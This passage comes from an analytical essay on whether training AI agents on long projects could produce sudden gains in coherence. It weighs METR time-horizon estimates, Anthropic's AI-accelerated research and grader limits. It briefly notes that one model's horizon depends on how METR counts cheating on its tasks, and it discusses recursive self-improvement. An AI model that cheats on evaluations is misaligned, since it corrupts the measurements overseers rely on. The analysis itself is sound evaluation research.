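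The improvement was also less abrupt than the totals suggest. Successes rose by about one per round before the surge and by about one and a half per round after it. The result comes from a single run, and the score of 84 may be slightly high because it was the best from any round, on the same test cases the researchers used to monitor progress. Even so, the run supports the idea that a self-reinforcing fault can hold back an agent that is otherwise able to improve. A success rate can also hide a growing fault, since the total kept rising for about six rounds while the errors spread.

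### Looking for a jump between releases

If training on long tasks produced sudden gains in coherence, the measured performance of released models might jump. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) traces it from 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Opus 4.6's time horizon was twice that of GPT-5.2, released only two months earlier.

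That apparent jump is uncertain because METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, so few remaining tasks could help measure its limit. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration could be real or a statistical artifact. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate depends mainly on how METR counts cheating (see the previous section).

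The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) introduced a new version of its task collection in January, the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, though the models themselves had not changed. The horizon's estimated doubling time for models since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. METR also explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it skips some releases, so a leap between two points on its chart may have happened in several smaller steps.

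Human working time is also an uneven measure of how hard tasks are for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Much of the tenfold rise from GPT-4 to o1 falls within the 2-to-30-minute range, but the more recent gains fall outside it and so can't be explained in the same way.

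Even an accurate horizon would measure coherence only indirectly. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks can all be scored automatically, involve no other agents and rarely carry severe penalties for mistakes. An agent can finish many such tasks without having to keep a hypothesis, a dataset and a conclusion consistent with each other.

METR has since tried to include less tidy work. Its newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), appeared in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks and finds that some abilities are still growing exponentially. But when models designed evaluations for METR's staff, the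 staff considered none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is roughly what one would expect if reinforcement learning improves performance on tasks that a program can check, and the gains carry over only partly to other tasks.

### A faster trend and its possible causes

The strongest evidence of acceleration comes from inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. METR spent 11 weeks studying research there and published its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. One measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that the score has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a confidence interval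 of 1.5 to 2.8.

Whether outsiders could have seen this is less clear. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the released models alone could fit a different story, in which progress took one step up with Claude Mythos and otherwise continued at its old rate. Three unreleased models make that story hard to maintain. With them, the record looks like a steeper slope, which is different from a single leap. (RSI in the title stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors.)

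A steeper slope alone doesn't show what caused it. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR also considered new staff, new data and a research breakthrough, and judged that these might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it lasted. Its best guess is that about 80% of the speed-up comes from Anthropic using AI in its own research. Readers can't check the reasoning because Anthropic had METR remove most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

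Even if the guess about who did the research is right, it doesn't establish what the research changed. AI systems might have helped to improve training on long tasks, clean the data or make the model more efficient, and any of these could raise the index. The index also combines many abilities, so it could rise quickly even if agents still lost track of their hypotheses.

There is also no single date to use for a before-and-after comparison. Moonshot AI was already rewarding whole research attempts in 2025, and Cursor and the makers of GLM-5.2 have since built similar methods into their training. Because the shift has been spread over many companies and releases, any benefit is probably part of the existing trend. The post *METR Time Horizons* estimates that horizons are growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027,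 once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computing and its budget can no longer multiply as quickly.

### Weighing the chances

Coherence might improve abruptly once it is trained for, because it still looks like a neglected weakness with an outsized effect. In the data-structure experiments, 30 updates on whole sequences were enough to produce a large lead on long sequences, with little difference on single operations. The agents in *FeatureArc* overlooked about 95% of inherited errors but fixed 68% of those they noticed. If they noticed half and still fixed 68% of those, they would repair 34% of inherited errors instead of 3.5%. Learning one habit, such as rerunning the earlier tests before adding new code, might achieve much of that improvement.

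However, whole projects give feedback slowly. The factory-building model needed about 450 updates to leave its plateau. If each update had to wait for a two-hour attempt to finish, that many updates would take 37 days, and with twelve-hour attempts they would take 225 days, however many attempts ran in parallel. Overlapping one round of attempts with the next would shorten this, but the model would then train on data from an older version of itself. At 768 attempts per update, the plateau would also use up almost 350,000 projects. A large company could perhaps afford that for short projects, but it would have to keep paying for months without visible progress.

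The grader is a more basic obstacle. The factories and the robot arm came with exact tests of success, so training could reinforce good attempts once they appeared. If a grader can't distinguish sound conclusions from plausible ones, its scores don't reward soundness, and no amount of training on them would produce an abrupt improvement in coherence.

Sudden improvement is therefore most likely in the parts of coherence that a program can check and that depend on one reusable habit, such as using the saved list of test photographs or tracing a table to the run that produced it. Gradual gains seem more likely in noticing that a late result undermines the original hypothesis, because this requires judgement that varies from project to project and that few graders can assess.

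Developers could find out earlier which kind of change is happening by measuring handovers throughout training. If handovers become steadily more reliable while the number of finished projects jumps, the jump is in the score rather than in the agent's coherence. If handovers improve suddenly while skill at separate stages stays level, the agent has learned something new about coherence. Project success alone can't show whether to continue training, because for hundreds of updates the factory problems that the model eventually mastered looked almost as hopeless as the ones it never solved.
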